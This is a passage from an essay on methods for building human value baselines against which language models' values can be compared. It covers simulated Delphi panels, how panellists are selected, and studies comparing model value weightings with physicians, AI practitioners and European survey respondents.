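Because human experts are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried language models as panellists. Lorenz and Fritz give one model five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona makes an estimate and explains it, a language model acting as mediator summarises the answers, and the personas revise their estimates.

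The estimates were often good. When the personas predicted how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity tests, the two strongest models' predictions correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel was on average 5.0 points from one of the human panels, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. Claude Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the same human panel. But researchers can't check predictions about values against real results, as they did with the cybersecurity tests, because there are none.

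The personas also added little variety. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 points after seeing the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one respondent than to five. Lorenz and Fritz warn that the spread within a simulated panel understates the uncertainty, and recommend looking at first-round answers and differences between models instead.

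The Spearman-Brown formula would not reveal this problem. If five personas' answers correlated at 0.9, the formula would give their average a reliability of 0.98, higher than that of 23 human experts in either column of the table. The formula counts everything the panellists share as signal, including a mistake or prejudice they all get from the same model. The high reliability would mean only that the researcher could expect the same answer if she asked the same model again.

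The pathology study by Pantanowitz and colleagues shows how easily a simulated panel reaches consensus. In 2024, the researchers tested three language models, each at three levels of randomness. All nine combinations reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the human experts did (83% to 100%, against 78%). But each simulated panel was a single model answering five times, with no rounds of feedback.

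At its least random setting, Llama 3 was perfectly consistent, but its ratings differed significantly from the human experts' on 46% of the questions. With more randomness, fewer differences were significant. Pantanowitz and colleagues take this as a sign of closer agreement with the experts, but more scattered answers could also make differences harder to detect. No combination of model and setting matched the human median on more than 47% of the questions, even though the models may have seen the original study in training. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the models' higher agreement reflects internal consistency and isn't evidence that their answers are more valid.

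More capable models might imitate experts better, but they still couldn't supply an independent human baseline, which is needed to compare a model's values with people's. Models that learned from much the same texts and went through similar training may agree with the model under test because they share its tendencies. Khan and Prithula's *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, for example, uses Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as a panel to judge how much protection students, data, schools and other parts of education deserve. Using that panel's ranking to assess ChatGPT would mean comparing ChatGPT partly with itself. Khan and Prithula don't propose this, and they say their method isn't meant to replace human expertise.

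If researchers first check a simulated panel against a human panel, they may be able to use it for new questions similar to those they checked. But Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated and human panels differed most where every panel was least certain. On values, researchers most need to know what people think about the contested items, and they would have to ask people to find out whether the simulation was right.

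Simulated panels are more useful for preparing a study. In one test, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that the models' estimates of ransom payments were too low, and traced this to an ambiguous instruction. When they reworded it, most of the gap disappeared. A trial run like this could reveal faulty questions before 23 experts see them.

Models can also join a human panel if the organisers keep the two sets of answers apart. *AI Delphi Experiment*, a small project on ethical dilemmas for AI systems, includes three models among its panellists but hides their answers from the human members until the second round. Only the humans' first-round answers could serve as a baseline for those models, because the models might have influenced the humans' second-round answers.

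## Would different people give a different baseline?

A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of opinion in the group it was drawn from, but that may be the wrong group. Suppose 70% of education researchers and 40% of classroom teachers think pupils should try to discover a rule before anyone explains it. A panel of 20 researchers might show support anywhere between about 50% and 90%, while a panel of 2,000 researchers would show support very close to 70%. A school that took the larger panel's result for the opinion of teachers would be more confident in it, but would still overestimate teachers' support by about 30 percentage points.

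### How panels acquire a slant

Choosing panellists for their knowledge (purposive selection) makes sense when few people know the subject. A random sample of adults would include hardly anyone who has taught alongside an AI tutor. But the organisers' criteria determine which kinds of knowledge count. If they look for people who have published on the subject, they will find mostly academics, because classroom teachers rarely publish.

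Many organisers then ask the panellists to nominate others, as Autenrieth did for his German panel. Nomination reaches people the organisers don't know of, but panellists tend to suggest colleagues they respect, who often agree with them. Suppose a profession is evenly divided between two schools of thought, and eight of the first ten panellists belong to the same one. Each nominates one person, and 80% of nominations stay within the nominator's own school. About seven of the ten newcomers will then belong to the dominant school, so doubling the panel only reduces that school's share from 80% to about 74%.

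Experts can also decline to join a panel. Someone who thinks AI tutors are a passing fad may not want to spend an afternoon rating 48 principles for them, so a panel on AI in schools probably includes too few people with that view.

### Who is an expert on values?

Nobody has a track record of correct value judgements, so organisers use knowledge of the field as a substitute.

There is a good case for including teachers on the panel. They have seen what happens when pupils get too much help or too little. They notice conflicts that outsiders miss, such as when comforting one child keeps 25 others waiting. They also have to live with the results of their decisions, which tends to discourage them from adopting principles that sound good but don't work.

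However, knowing the consequences of a choice doesn't settle how much each one matters. Isaac Kohane, chair of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, gives a medical example in *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*, an October 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette. He says some people want to live as long as possible, while others "just want to make it to their daughter's wedding". A cancer specialist can estimate how many months a treatment would add and how ill it would make the patient, but she has no special authority over whether those months are worth it.

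Pupils and parents are in a similar position to patients. A teacher may know that referral gets more unhappy children to a counsellor, but a mother may still object to a machine telling the school that her son was crying. Experts can also have their own interests. Teachers may be right that the tutor should refer pupils to a teacher, but that answer also helps to keep teachers necessary.

Experts therefore deserve more trust on what will happen than on what people should want. Most items on a value panel mix the two questions. For an item about school policy, an organiser could separate them by asking teachers to predict how pupils would fare under each policy, then asking parents and pupils which outcome they prefer.

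### American doctors and patient autonomy

A study of medical ethics shows how a model can appear to differ from one group of experts. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations. They labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or not affecting each of four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (treating people fairly).

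Twenty-five US physicians chose one recommendation per case, without seeing the labels or one another's answers. They answered only once, so this was a survey of experts, not a Delphi panel. Twelve language models, instructed to respond as an experienced physician, answered every case ten times.

The researchers then worked backwards from the choices to the weight that each physician or model gave to each principle, using this formula:

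log(p / (1 − p)) = wAΔA + wBΔB + wNΔN + wJΔJ

Here p is the probability of choosing the first recommendation. Each Δ is how much better the first recommendation does than the second on one principle, from −2 to 2, and each w is that principle's weight. Suppose a patient refuses a feeding tube, and the first recommendation is to respect the refusal while the second is to insert the tube. The first promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the second does the opposite, so ΔA is 2 and ΔB is −2. If the other two principles don't apply, the right-hand side is twice the difference between the weights for autonomy and beneficence. A computer finds the four weights that best predict the choices across all 50 cases, then converts them to percentages that add up to 100.

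| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with the highest weight on autonomy | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Physician with the lowest weight on autonomy | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

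These percentages are not shares of decisions. If we reverse the conversion, the pooled physicians would respect the refusal in the feeding-tube example about 56% of the time, and GPT-5.2 about 22% of the time. The difference is real, but the converted figures of 43.7% and 6.1% make it look larger.

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's four percentages were from the physicians' pooled percentages, and compared this with how far each physician was from the others. Eight models were within the range that covered 95% of the physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) were outside it, and each gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

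That comparison understates how similar the models are. All 12 gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any individual physician. Gemini 3 Pro gave it the most weight of any model, but 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more. Gemini's profile would be ordinary for one physician on this panel, but it would be unusual for 12 physicians to all give autonomy less weight than the pooled panel did.

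The comparison with physicians holds up better than each model's ranking of the four principles. When eight other physicians relabelled the recommendations and the researchers recalculated the weights, the models closest to the physicians and furthest from them stayed much the same. However, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four. The results also depend on the model version. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's, and its overall profile was just inside the physicians' range.

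The physicians were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, who gave about an hour without pay. An earlier version of the paper had 20 physicians and put the weight on autonomy at 44.4%, so adding five more barely changed it. We would expect this if the new physicians came from the same professional circle, but the original 20 presumably still made up most of the panel, so the weight might have changed little anyway.

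### Doctors in other countries

Kohane, a co-author of the paper, also runs the Human Values Project, which has put dilemmas like these to doctors around the world. He told the Harvard Gazette that American doctors care much more about patient autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe do. He also said that, on average, the models' answers match those of doctors around the world more often than those of doctors in the United States.

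If he is right, models that seem to neglect autonomy compared with an American panel could look normal compared with a panel in Seoul or São Paulo. The interview gives no figures by country, so it doesn't show how large the differences are or whether the four outlying models would fall within the range in other countries.

Kohane suggests that American doctors stress autonomy because of their education or because they fear malpractice lawsuits. If a doctor respects a patient's refusal because she might otherwise be sued, her answer partly reflects American law, and a hospital under different laws has little reason to use it as a baseline for its model.

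According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), someone at a conference asked Kohane whether ethical codes for medical AI would have to vary by ZIP code. He replied that developers can and should adjust models to reflect local differences. On that view each place needs its own baseline, but someone has to decide how small a place can be. American doctors disagreed a good deal among themselves, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation.

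### AI practitioners and the public

The choice between experts and the public can also change the result. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared language models with two groups from an earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues: 140 people who work on AI and 607 people chosen to match the US population. From 12 values for responsible AI, such as privacy and fairness, each person had picked the five they considered most important.

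The main analysis covers the eight models that answered most consistently. These models, which include o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3, are now rather old. Taken together, their five most popular values were the same as the practitioners' five: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's five included performance instead of fairness. Across all 12 values, the models' Spearman correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners and from 0.37 to 0.53 with the public.

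All eight models ranked the values more like the practitioners than like the public. A researcher who had only the practitioners' answers would conclude that the models rank values much as people do, while one who had only the public's would find moderate correlations that could be due to chance, since 12 values are too few to establish a correlation of 0.5. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, so these are not eight independent results.

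Yamani and colleagues suggest that practitioners influence the models while building them. Alternatively, practitioners and models may both have absorbed the same published guidelines on AI ethics. The 12 values come from a list of AI ethics principles, and people who work on AI are more likely than the general public to have read them.

The pattern was weaker when the models rated how important values are in particular settings, such as medicine and music streaming. Five of the eight models had statistically significant correlations with the public and four with the practitioners, although the researchers judged the models closer to the practitioners overall. Five of the eight also rated every value very or extremely important, which is a ceiling effect. The models rated human autonomy lowest, but it was among the values that practitioners most often called extremely important. The settings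 and the people differ from those in the medical study, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### Fifty thousand Europeans

A much larger comparison lets us ask which kinds of people models resemble most. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used answers from 50,116 people in 30 countries who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. Its questions on values and opinions cover subjects such as trust, income inequality, climate change and gay rights. The researchers asked ten models 47 of these questions, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer to each.

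For each question, they divided the distance between a person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers, and subtracted the result from 1. A person's alignment score is the average of these results over the questions that every model answered, so a score of 1 means identical answers.

The ten models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Scores were higher for people with more education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. They were also higher for people who were financially comfortable, less religious or more interested in politics. People who felt most secure about their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least secure, and Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The largest gap was between countries, with Sweden scoring 0.090 higher than Bulgaria.

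On a question with answers from 0 to 10, Sweden's lead is equivalent to about one point, and the income gap to less than half a point. Most of these differences are modest, but they matter for Delphi panels because most favour the kind of person organisers tend to invite. For example, a panel of published researchers contains many people with doctorates. If the pattern also holds for questions about teaching, which the survey didn't ask, such a panel will make a model look closer to people in general than it is.

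Drawing panellists from several countries seems more useful than balancing their ages and incomes within one. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of characteristics such as age and income, the differences between countries hardly changed. A person's country predicted the alignment score at least as well as 15 social characteristics together. But country and social characteristics combined explained only between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model, so most of the disagreement was between people from the same country with similar social characteristics.

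The effect of country also depended on what counted as a value. For most models, country explained much less on the 21 questions about abstract values, such as how much a person resembles someone who likes adventure. A German panel's views on general principles may therefore apply more widely than its views on particular school policies.

High scores need careful interpretation, however. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The researchers also questioned the models only in English and had to leave out eight questions, mostly on controversial subjects or particular institutions, because not every model would answer them.

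### Other ways to build a human baseline

#### One-off surveys

A survey can reach people whom no organiser would think to nominate, and a random sample allows proper margins of error. It records people's existing opinions, even if they have never thought about the question. A father who has never seen an AI tutor can still answer whether it should comfort his son, without hearing any arguments that might change his mind.

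Using an existing survey saves money, but its questions were written for other purposes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) builds its human baseline from the World Values Survey, a decades-old international survey. The researchers had to link each question to one or more of Schwartz's ten basic values, and they let language models decide by majority vote. The human baseline therefore depends partly on how models interpret the questions. Wightman and colleagues avoided this survey because models have probably seen its questions and results in training.

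#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people more time and information than a survey does. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

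In a citizens' assembly, experts explain the likely consequences and citizens decide what matters, whereas a Delphi panel gives both jobs to the experts. But assembly members talk face to face, so confident speakers can dominate, as Dalkey described, and the organisers' choice of expert witnesses can bias the discussion. Assemblies are also expensive, and they normally produce recommendations, which researchers would still have to turn into a value ordering.

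#### Q methodology

In Q methodology, people sort statements into columns, each with a fixed number of places. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people living in 22 countries sort 140 moral statements. The nine columns ran from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest) and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

Only eight statements fit in the top column, so the ceiling effect that spoiled Autenrieth's ratings can't occur. But someone who thinks 20 statements are equally vital must place 12 of them in lower columns.

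Researchers then compare whole sorts to find groups of people who arranged the statements in similar ways. Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. The sorts of 22 people defined the first, eight the second and five the third. Separating viewpoints is useful on contested questions because a model can be close to one and far from another, and a single average would hide that difference.

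The 35 people were a purposive sample, so the results don't show that 63% of humanity favours Empathic Protection. The method is good at finding which viewpoints exist, but poor at estimating how many people hold each one. Leaving out any one person hardly changed the three viewpoints, but, like resampling, this test can't reveal a viewpoint that nobody in the group holds.

Twelve models ranked the same 140 statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and a program placed their rankings in the nine columns. The models' sorts resembled the people's only weakly. The researchers correlated each model's average sort at each setting with the human viewpoint it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33.

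This may be partly because sorting 140 statements at once is hard for a model. GPT-5.1's pairwise choices about teaching were almost perfectly consistent, but its sorts correlated with one another at only about 0.48. Rewording the prompt made the sorts even less consistent. If a model can't reproduce its own ordering, a low correlation with people's orderings is weak evidence about its values.

The study's main measures rely on the variation between a model's repeated sorts, so two Qwen models that gave the same sort every time got no score. The simpler correlations are a better guide for comparing value orderings.

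#### What a Delphi panel adds

Surveys and Q studies normally collect each person's view once, while citizens' assemblies let members persuade one another openly. A Delphi panel has members exchange reasons anonymously and records each person's answers before and after. It can also include specialists who would never be free in the same week. These advantages don't require the panellists to be professionals, since parents can read a teacher's reasons as easily as another teacher can.

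Organisers can also combine the designs. Teachers, parents and older pupils could form separate panels and sort the same 40 statements about AI tutors into fixed columns, then sort them again after reading reasons from all three groups. If the three orderings still differed, researchers could compare the AI tutor's choices with each one, and a school could see which group's priorities they most resemble.
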